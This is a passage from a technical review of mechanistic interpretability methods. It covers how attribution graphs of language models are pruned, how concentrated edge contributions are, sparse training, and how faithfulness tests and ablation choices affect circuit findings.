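For one prompt, in which the model completes a made-up acronym, they report the results of four node thresholds.

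| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 80% to 70% removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12. The loss of completeness per node removed grows steadily as the threshold falls, and these figures give no particular reason to stop at 80%.

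### Building only the influential part

Ranking all the nodes requires the whole graph, which takes one backward pass per active feature. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only the part they are likely to keep. They start by computing the edges into the output tokens. They then use the edges found so far to estimate each node's influence, pick the most influential features whose input edges they haven't yet computed, and compute those edges. They repeat this until they have computed the input edges of a set number of features. They treat the remaining features as error nodes.

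In the small example, the first step finds the edges from m1, m2 and m3 to the output. If the search stops after expanding m1 and m2, it misses the edge from m1 to m3 and estimates m1's influence as 0.6 instead of 0.65. Such estimates are never too high, because the normalised edges are never negative and each expansion only adds paths. Every missing path goes through an unexpanded feature, so the search can't underestimate any node's influence by more than the combined estimate for all the unexpanded features, which here is 0.1. A researcher can use this limit to check whether stopping early could have changed the ranking.

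Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a version of this method to study whether Qwen-3 models have already determined a later word, such as "accountant", when they output "a" or "an". They expanded at most 7,500 features per prompt. For the outputs, they included the most likely tokens until these covered 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten tokens. Building a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

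Mazur and colleagues had a harder case, with 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. They limited each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which took about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. They merged the contributions of unexpanded features into "truncation-error" nodes, separate from the transcoder's errors, so the inputs to each expanded feature still added up almost exactly.

When they later pruned these graphs at 80% and 98%, the number of nodes fell only about 2.4-fold and the number of edges 10-fold. They had already left most features unexpanded and merged each feature's copies at different positions, which cut a typical image graph from about 10,000 nodes to 1,000. They also kept all the error nodes. The tenfold reduction that Ameisen and colleagues report therefore depends on starting from a nearly complete graph.

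### Three ways to stop

A researcher can also keep a fixed number of edges, as Kervadec and colleagues do in their best-first search, instead of using a local threshold or a cumulative share. Each rule holds a different quantity constant across prompts.

Two hypothetical prompts illustrate the difference. In both, every edge goes straight to the output. On the first, five edges contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. On the second, 20 edges contribute 0.05 each.

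| Rule | Held constant | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local threshold of 0.08 | Smallest share of a node that an edge may supply | 3 edges, 90% | 0 edges, 0% |
| Cumulative share of 80% | Share of the influence kept | 2 edges, 80% | 16 edges, 80% |
| Five edges | Size of the graph | 5 edges, 100% | 5 edges, 25% |

A cumulative share is useful for comparing how complex different computations are, because the number of edges needed to reach 80% can be compared across them. It doesn't control the size of the graph, so a prompt with widely spread influence may produce a graph too large to read. A fixed number of edges guarantees a readable graph but may leave out most of the computation. A local threshold guarantees neither a readable graph nor one that covers most of the computation, but it is the only one of the three methods that can be applied to an edge using only information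 from the node it enters.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a fourth rule, which drops every edge whose weight is below a fixed threshold before any normalisation. A node with small inputs can therefore lose all of them, even if one supplies most of its value.

At each node, Liu and colleagues rank the incoming edges by the total influence of their sources on that node and keep the top ones up to a fixed cumulative share of that influence. They then remove nodes that no longer lead anywhere. Because the share is applied at each node separately, an unimportant node that stays in the graph keeps the same share of its incoming influence as an important one.

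### Where the thresholds come from

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set the thresholds by hand, trying to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

The same numbers are now the defaults in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen used the library with 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also used it, but with 95% for edges, and they pruned the graphs in one figure at 50%. Liu and colleagues used 80% and 98% for two models but 90% and 99% for a third, Llama 3.1 8B. Because 80% is the library's default, its use in many papers isn't independent evidence that it is a good choice.

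*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also uses 80% and 95%, but it first keeps only the 4,096 most influential features. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt would exceed that limit after about 41 tokens. For longer prompts, the 80% applies only to the influence among the features that were kept, so it covers a smaller share of the original graph.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps 95% of the influence by default, which typically reduces the number of features from 600–5,000 to 200–700. On the acronym prompt, keeping 80% of the influence left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% left 236. Two papers can therefore report circuits of very different sizes for the same computation only because their thresholds differ.

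## How concentrated the contributions are

A small graph can contain most of the influence only if a few edges account for most of it. Researchers can measure this concentration from the scores alone, or run pruned graphs of many sizes and compare their predictions with the full model's.

### Measuring concentration from the scores

A cumulative curve ranks the edges from most to least influential and plots the share of total influence kept against the share of edges kept, for every possible cut-off. If every edge had the same influence, the curve would be a straight line. The more concentrated the influence is, the faster the curve rises at the start. In the earlier graph with two tokens and three middle nodes, the nine edges have a total influence of 2.05, and the top four account for 84% of it.

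A single number, the effective number of paths, can summarise the same information for paths. If the path weights p₁, p₂, … are never negative and sum to 1, their entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number of paths is eᴴ. Ten equally strong paths have an effective number of 10, and the number falls towards 1 as one path comes to dominate. The seven paths in the small graph have weights of 0.54, 0.24, 0.06, 0.06, 0.05, 0.045 and 0.005, so

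H = 0.333 + 0.343 + 0.169 + 0.169 + 0.150 + 0.140 + 0.026 = 1.33

and the effective number is 3.8. Influence is therefore about as spread out as it would be over four equal paths. Very weak paths barely count. Without the weakest one, the effective number would be 3.7.

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies this measure to paths through the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and the model selects which ones process each token. With 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, there are about 10²⁹ possible sequences of first-choice experts. Over 7.18 million tokens, a model with ordinary routing used 5.1 million different sequences, with an effective number of 2.3 million. A model designed to make similar choices of expert in neighbouring layers used 6.3 million, with an effective number of 4.8 million. The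 effective number can't exceed the number of tokens in the sample, so a larger sample might give much higher values.

### Concentrated edges and scattered paths

Influence can be concentrated at every node and still be spread over a huge number of paths. In the earlier 12-layer example, the residual connection carries 80% of the influence at every node and 12 heads share the rest equally. Each layer has 13 options, but the effective number is only 2.71. Effective numbers multiply across layers, giving 2.71¹², or about 158,000, effective paths. That is roughly one in 150 million of the 23 trillion paths, but still far too many to read. With 32 layers of 32 heads and the same residual share, the effective number of paths would be about 4 × 10¹⁶.

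Small losses at each node also multiply. Suppose a model has 24 sublayers (12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs), and pruning keeps edges that carry 90% of each node's input. A path survives only if pruning keeps all 24 of its edges, so the share of the path total that survives is

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. To preserve 90% of the path total, pruning would have to keep 99.6% of the input at every node. In a model with 64 sublayers, keeping 90% at each node would leave only about 0.1% of the path total.

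The size of these losses doesn't determine how much the output changes. If the edges kept at each node add up to a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the full sum, pruning mostly shortens the vectors, and the final normalisation restores their length. The prediction could then stay almost the same even with only 8% of the path total left. But if the dropped edges carried the fact that decided the answer, the prediction could change completely.

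When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 modules from their image network, only about one path in a thousand remained, but the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. The number or total weight of the surviving paths therefore doesn't reliably predict the output error, so researchers have to measure the error itself.

### Error at 26 graph sizes

Kervadec and colleagues measured how concentrated the contributions are in ten open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. They used 5,000 passages, averaging 40 words each, from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they scored the edges by L1 share and used their best-first search to build graphs of 26 fixed sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of the edges. This produced about 1.3 million graphs. They call each graph an s-Trace, where s is its size.

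They tested each graph by setting all the other edges to zero and running the model again. Their measure of error is the total variation distance between the new and original predictions,

½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

where P(v) is the probability that the full model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability from the pruned graph. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pruned graph gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

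Testing the graphs took much longer than finding them. For 100 passages and a 13-billion-parameter model, scoring the edges took just over two hours and the search took 50 minutes, while testing 26 graphs per passage took 32 hours in total.

Kervadec and colleagues also recorded how large a graph had to be to reproduce the top part of the full model's probability distribution, counting down from the most likely token. The table gives the approximate results for all ten models. The middle column gives the number of edges each percentage represents for a 50-token text in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

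| Share of edges | Edges for 50 tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 127 | Error begins to fall steeply |
| 0.1% | 1,271 | Recovers the most likely token |
| 1% | 12,711 | Recovers the top 40% to 60% of the probability |
| More than 1% | More than 12,711 | Error falls slowly |

The smallest graphs have high error partly because the model is deep. In a 32-layer model, every path from a token to the output has 64 edges, but for a 50-token text, 0.001% of the edges is only 13. A graph that small can't contain a complete path, so it can't carry any information from the prompt to the prediction. Because the search starts at the output, these graphs consist almost entirely of edges in the last layers.

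The gains slow down after 1%. Once a graph had recovered the top 10% of the probability, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of edges by about the same factor. Getting beyond 60% took about ten times as many edges.

These results can support opposite summaries. Kervadec and colleagues report "pervasive sparsity", while an earlier paper from the same group, *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), says they "do not find evidence for pervasive sparse computation in LLMs". The later figures show that the contributions to the choice of the most likely token are highly concentrated, but the contributions to the full distribution are not. Even after 99.9% of the edges are removed, over a thousand remain for a sentence or two of text, which is still a lot for a person to read.

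A better search could find smaller graphs with the same error, so these sizes are upper limits on how many edges a model needs. The search can add edges into nodes that hardly affect the output, and it never removes an edge it has added. It did better than a random search that took residual and MLP edges first at every size, but this comparison doesn't show how close it came to the best possible graph. The sizes also depend on setting the dropped edges to zero, which can put the model into states it wouldn't normally enter.

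As a further check, Kervadec and colleagues removed the selected attention and MLP edges and kept everything else. The prediction stayed the same when they removed up to about 0.01% of the edges, but the error became very high soon after. The search therefore finds edges that the model relies on, even if it doesn't find the smallest set.

### Which edges the small graphs contain

In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, early and early-middle layers supplied about 80% of the edges in graphs containing only 0.1% of all edges. Later layers supplied a growing share as the graphs got larger. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that early layers produce a rough prediction and later layers refine it.

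In graphs with 0.1% of the edges, about 30% of the included edges were residual connections, 20% were MLP edges and 50% were attention edges, although attention makes up over 99% of the full graph. In the 32-layer model with a 50-token text, the same mix would include about 12% of all residual edges, 16% of all MLP edges and 0.05% of all attention edges. As the graphs grew beyond 1% of the edges, attention's share increased.

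The scoring method favours MLP edges over attention edges, because an MLP edge shares the contribution to a node only with the residual connection. Still, a graph with so few attention edges can recover the most likely token, so most attention edges aren't needed to recover it.

### Texts that need more edges

To compare texts, Kervadec and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of error against graph size, which they call computation density. It is small if a few edges are enough to reproduce the prediction and large if the error stays high until the graph is nearly complete.

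Texts that needed more edges in one model tended to need more in the others. The correlation between two models' densities averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.71. Density correlated weakly with the entropy of a model's output, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is, with an average of 0.22 and a range of 0.04 to 0.37. Density was lower when the predicted word was common, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22. The earlier paper also found that density falls as the model receives more context.

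The link with word frequency may exist because a small graph can predict common words without using much of the prompt. The link with uncertainty may come partly from the error measure. A pruned graph can have a low error just by strongly favouring one token if the full model gives that token a probability of 0.99, but it has to match hundreds of probabilities if the full model spreads its prediction over hundreds of tokens.

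It is also unclear which part of the curve these correlations describe. The paper says the area uses the logarithm of graph size, but its formula uses the size itself. Under the formula, graphs with up to 1% of the edges cover a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. If Kervadec and colleagues used the formula, the correlations mostly describe the slow improvement in large graphs, not the small graphs that recover the most likely token.

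### Training a model to use fewer attention edges

Standard training rewards a model for good predictions but not for making them with few edges. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on the number of attention edges. They gave each edge a gate that opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. A closed gate sets the edge to exactly zero. They minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target, and strengthened the penalty whenever the loss was below that target.

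The final GPT-2 model used 0.22% of its attention edges, and the final OLMo model used 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten edges per head for a 64-token text. The targets allowed a small increase in loss, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, and both models stayed within 0.01 of their targets.

Some of the removed edges probably led to attention sinks, which are tokens an ordinary head can attend to when it has no useful information to move. A head with gates can close all its edges instead. From the sixth layer onwards, the heads in the sparse GPT-2 put almost no attention on the first token.

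Draye and colleagues then measured how many components a task needs. They ranked heads by the effect of patching each one, kept the top heads, froze the rest, and found the smallest number that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. They did the same for attention edges. Across several tasks, including completing names and finding a later year, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61 of its 144.

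Training reduced the number of active attention edges more than 200-fold in both models, but the circuits shrank at most 97-fold. A typical circuit therefore takes up a larger share of the active edges than before, so the drop in edges doesn't mean that influence became more concentrated among those still in use.

Attribution graphs also became simpler, because the influence behind each edge passed through fewer attention heads. The sparse GPT-2 needed, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions within heads to account for 90% of that influence. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

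### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model had less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

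They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string. For each task, they used gradient descent to search for the fewest nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed every other node at its average value over the training data.

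The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) with the same prediction loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. An edge in this circuit is one nonzero weight, which the model uses at every token position, so these counts aren't comparable with the thousands of edges in an s-Trace.

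In the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the comparison on short English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

The post also gives reasons not to treat the size of the smallest circuit as a direct measure of concentration. The pruned models had shorter residual vectors, and the final normalisation scaled them up, so a few nodes could have the effect of many. When the researcher held the normalisation factors at their original values, the same loss required much larger circuits. The search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A search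 that optimises the answer directly can therefore build a small circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

### Concentration as a product of training

Both kinds of sparse training show that two models with nearly the same prediction loss can need very different numbers of heads or weights for the same answer, so the task doesn't determine how many components a model uses. If ordinary training produces a model that needs 61 heads, even a perfect search can't reduce that number to nine without changing the model.

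One reason dense models use so many connections may be that their features share a residual stream with relatively few dimensions, which can connect unrelated features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers study such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrite it as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which is the direct effect of one token, position or learned feature on another unit or on the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model and too many to read.

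Draye and colleagues conclude that sparse training reorganised GPT-2's computation as well as removing edges from it, rather than simply revealing a small circuit that was already in the dense model. The most important heads in the sparse and original models overlapped by about 40% to 50% on two tasks. Individual attention edges overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

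Some mechanisms found in sparse models may still carry over to dense ones. In one of their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

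*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they haven't been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Draye and colleagues' method takes much less computation, one to two weeks on a single H100 GPU per model, but it leaves the MLPs as dense as before.

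## Testing whether the pruned graph explains the output

An edge's contribution score doesn't establish whether the edge affects the answer. Later components may not use what a high-scoring edge adds, and a low-scoring edge can determine the answer by changing where a head attends. Suppose a head gives two names equal attention scores before the softmax. If a small edge adds 2 to the first name's score, the attention weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.88 and 0.12. A head that copies the name it attends to will now mostly copy the first one. A frozen graph treats the new weights as constants, so it doesn't attribute this change to the edge.

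### Keeping the graph and removing it

A sufficiency test keeps the edges in the pruned graph and replaces the values on all other edges. If the output hardly changes, the graph is enough to produce it. A necessity test replaces the values on the kept edges and leaves the rest of the model alone. If the model still produces the output, it has another way to do so.

A graph can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either would be enough, a graph with only the first head is sufficient but not necessary. A graph with only one step of a two-step mechanism may be necessary but not sufficient.

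Another version of the sufficiency test runs the model on a contrasting prompt and restores the graph's components to their values on the original prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the restored information can also travel along edges outside the graph. Running the original prompt and replacing everything outside the graph prevents this.

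A similar leak occurs when a test keeps every outgoing edge of the selected nodes instead of only the selected edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests on circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping all outgoing edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing a claim about specific edges therefore requires keeping only those edges.

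### Self-repair

A necessity test can underestimate a component's contribution because of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 to the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". When a researcher removes it, a later head that normally adds 0.5 might add 2.5 instead, so the difference falls by only 1. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing a long vector shortens the residual stream and the final normalisation then scales up what remains.

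Makou and colleagues say that redundant and compensating routes are one reason several edges can each be dispensable on their own. Compensation matters less in a sufficiency test, because the test fixes what a backup head outside the graph passes on, so that head can't respond. To check for self-repair, a researcher can remove the suspected backups together with the main head, or remove the main head while holding later components at their original values. In the example, the second check would show the full drop of 3.

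### Random graphs of the same size

A pruned graph should also do better than a random graph with the same number of edges, but this test is too easy if every edge is equally likely to be chosen. For a 50-token text in a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer, a random 0.1% of the edges would include only about two MLP edges and three residual edges, and would almost never connect a token to the output.

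This is why Kervadec and colleagues' random baseline favours residual and MLP edges. Their s-Traces still beat it, so the result doesn't come only from keeping the model's main connections.

### What replaces a removed edge

All these tests depend on the replacement value, which can be zero (zero ablation), an average over prompts (mean ablation), or the value from another prompt (resample ablation, also called activation patching).

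Suppose a component adds (10, 1) when the answer is "Mary" and (10, −1) when it is "John". The 10 is the same on every prompt and might signal that the next word should be a name. On a "Mary" prompt, zero ablation replaces the output with (0, 0), which removes both numbers. Mean ablation over equal numbers of "Mary" and "John" prompts gives (10, 0), which removes only the information about which name is correct. Resampling from a "John" prompt gives (10, −1), which is evidence for the wrong name.

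Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for completing names in GPT-2 small, and showed that its score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. The original test replaced each head's output with its mean, except at the token positions where the circuit used that head, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of whole heads, the median recovery was well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads. Scores also fell when they replaced the same components at every token position.

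The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its edges supplies only the positions of the tokens, which don't change between prompts. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which puts the same positions back. Three discovery methods based on resampling had appeared to miss part of the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when the correct circuit was also defined by resampling.

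Contribution scores measure the whole vector, including parts that stay the same across prompts. They are therefore better suited to zero ablation than to tests with contrasting prompts, where keeping a component that does the same thing on both prompts doesn't improve the result.

### A faithfulness score

*MIB* measures faithfulness as the share of the full model's behaviour that a pruned graph recovers:

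f = (m(graph) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, and "empty" means that the test has replaced every edge. Suppose the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 4 in the full model, 3.3 in the pruned graph and 0.5 in the empty graph. Then

f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8

If the pruned graph gave a difference of 4.7 instead, f would be 1.2. This can happen when pruning removes components that favour "John", so a higher score isn't always better if the aim is to explain what the model does.

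The score Wang and colleagues used divides the graph's logit difference by the full model's, which can give misleading averages. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the graph has differences of 3 and 1. Dividing the graph's average difference by the full model's gives 98%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The 98% looks excellent even though the graph's difference isn't close to the full model's on either prompt.

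Miller and colleagues found this problem in the names circuit, where some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average. The logit difference also compares only two tokens, so a graph could score perfectly while predicting a third. Measures that compare the full probability distributions, such as total variation distance, would detect this.

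### Methods based on interventions and training

Contribution scores can be checked against methods that select edges by their effect on the answer. ACDC, described earlier, measures these effects directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each edge.

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects with gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

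where a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, and the derivative says how m responds to a small change in v's input. The estimate can be wrong when the change is large. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's input falls from 1 to −4, its output falls by only 1. The gradient at the original input is 1, which predicts a fall of 5.

Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. The ReLU's gradient is 1 for a fifth of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the prediction becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps and recomputes the model's activations at each step.

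ACDC and attribution patching evaluate edges individually. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead train a mask for all the edges together. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original value and its value from a contrasting prompt. Training keeps the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most of these numbers towards 0, and a final step rounds each one to 0 or 1.

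On a names task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the better of ACDC and edge attribution patching, at the same faithfulness. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning matched the full model's performance on true-or-false expressions with about 1,550 of 3.88 million edges, or 0.04%. These edges connect whole components and apply at every token position, so the percentage isn't comparable with the size of an s-Trace.

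### Information flow routes on the benchmark

To compare information flow routes with other methods, *MIB* scores each edge by how close one component's output is to the next component's input, then builds graphs greedily, starting from the model's output. The table shows the area between each method's faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. The multiple-choice task is about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and ARC consists of school science questions.

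| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Names, Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
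| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| ARC easy, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes beat random graphs in eight of the eleven cases, sometimes barely, and did worse in the other three. EAP-IG-inputs was far better in every case. The random baseline is also weak. A method that recovered nothing with up to half the edges and everything with all of them would score about 0.75, with 0.5 from the first half of the curve and 0.25 from the second. The score of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 on names therefore means that, at some sizes, the graph was further from the full model than an empty graph.

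The benchmark's design explains some of the gap. Its tests replace edge values with values from contrasting prompts, which information flow routes don't use. But edge attribution patching also outperformed them in all eleven cases when it used mean values instead of contrasting ones. Another likely reason is that gradients measure effects on the two answers being compared, while proximity measures only an edge's share of the next node. *MIB* didn't test proximity scores combined into influence over all paths, which might do better than the greedy search it used.

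Information flow routes did better on a model trained to use a known circuit for the names task. They ranked a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit with probability 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Patching each edge directly scored 0.28, even though it measures individual effects exactly. *MIB* suggests that this method may have scored low because it used fewer examples and tested each edge separately.

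*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later submissions to the benchmark from three teams, but its results tables don't include information flow routes. One submission, Isolating Path Effects, removes the effect of a whole path instead of a single edge. It scored 0.02 on names in GPT-2 small, among the best results, but did worse on names in Qwen 2.5 (0.57) and arithmetic in Llama 3.1 (0.54).

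*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests the RelP method on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks. RelP computes gradients while treating some nonlinear steps as constants, much like a backward pass through a frozen model. The paper reports that RelP works well for edges between large components, so a method can freeze parts of a model and still get good results.

Another successful submission removed edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the training data. Signs also matter when two paths cancel, because a cut-off that keeps one and drops the other can change the answer, even though removing both would not. Researchers should therefore measure the signed effect of each path and of the two together before calling either important.

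### Perturbing an attribution graph

An attribution graph also predicts how changing one node will affect others. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions by changing groups of features and measuring the effect on later features and on the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "36+59=" with 95, but it answered 98 when they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. Only the last digit changed, to the last digit of 9 + 9, which supports the graph's separation of the routes that compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

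These tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers with the largest effect. They also made the same changes in the error-corrected substitute and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause.

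The graph omits effects that work by changing attention. The perturbation experiments on individual prompts kept attention weights fixed, so they couldn't reveal these effects either. In the graph for completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. Letting the model recompute its attention after a perturbation would help check this.

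The graph leaves out inactive features as well as the causes hidden behind error nodes, although a feature's inactivity can affect the output. In one circuit, features for a known person suppress features that would make the model decline to answer. The graph doesn't show the suppressed features unless a researcher adds them.

Finally, the transcoder may reach the right values by a different mechanism than the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in the first layer. If the original model uses the longer chain, the simpler graph reproduces its values but misrepresents how the model computed them.

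### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The graph works alone, but removing it barely changes the answer | Another route or self-repair | Remove suspected backups together with the graph |
| Removing the graph changes the answer, but the graph fails alone | Missing steps or many small missing edges | Lower the threshold |
| Faithfulness is well above 1 | Pruning removed components that oppose the answer | Measure signed effects |
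| Faithfulness changes greatly with the type of ablation | The graph handles constant and varying information differently | Decide which information belongs to the task |
| The average is good, but scores vary widely | Errors cancel, or the full model's logit difference is close to zero | Examine individual prompts |
| Keeping whole nodes works, but keeping only selected edges fails | Unselected edges carry needed information | Test at the level of edges |
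| A random graph does equally well | Residual and MLP edges explain the result | Compare the choice of attention edges separately |
| A high-scoring edge has no effect | Later components ignore it, another path cancels it, or self-repair hides it | Follow its effect through later nodes |
| A perturbation has an unexpected effect | Attention changed, an error node hid a cause, or the transcoder uses another mechanism | Recompute attention and compare each later layer |

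## Whether the surviving paths belong to the prompt or the task

A pruned graph made from one prompt describes one prediction. Researchers usually want to explain a task, such as completing names or adding numbers, so they combine the graphs from many prompts and call the result the task's circuit. The circuit's edges can depend on how the graphs are combined. The model may also use different edges for different prompts within the same task, in which case a single circuit may not describe its computation on any of those prompts well.

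### Six ways to combine the graphs

Suppose five prompts test the same task, and we measure the influence of five edges on each one. We also measure their influence on a contrasting prompt that looks similar but doesn't require the task.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
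| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.12 |

If an edge needs a score of at least 0.1 to survive, six common rules give six different results.

| Rule | Task graph |
|---|---|
| Union: survives on any prompt | A, B, C, D, E |
| Intersection: survives on every prompt | A |
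| Frequency: survives on at least three prompts | A, B, E |
| Average score | A, B, C, D |
| Average score minus the contrast | B, C, D |
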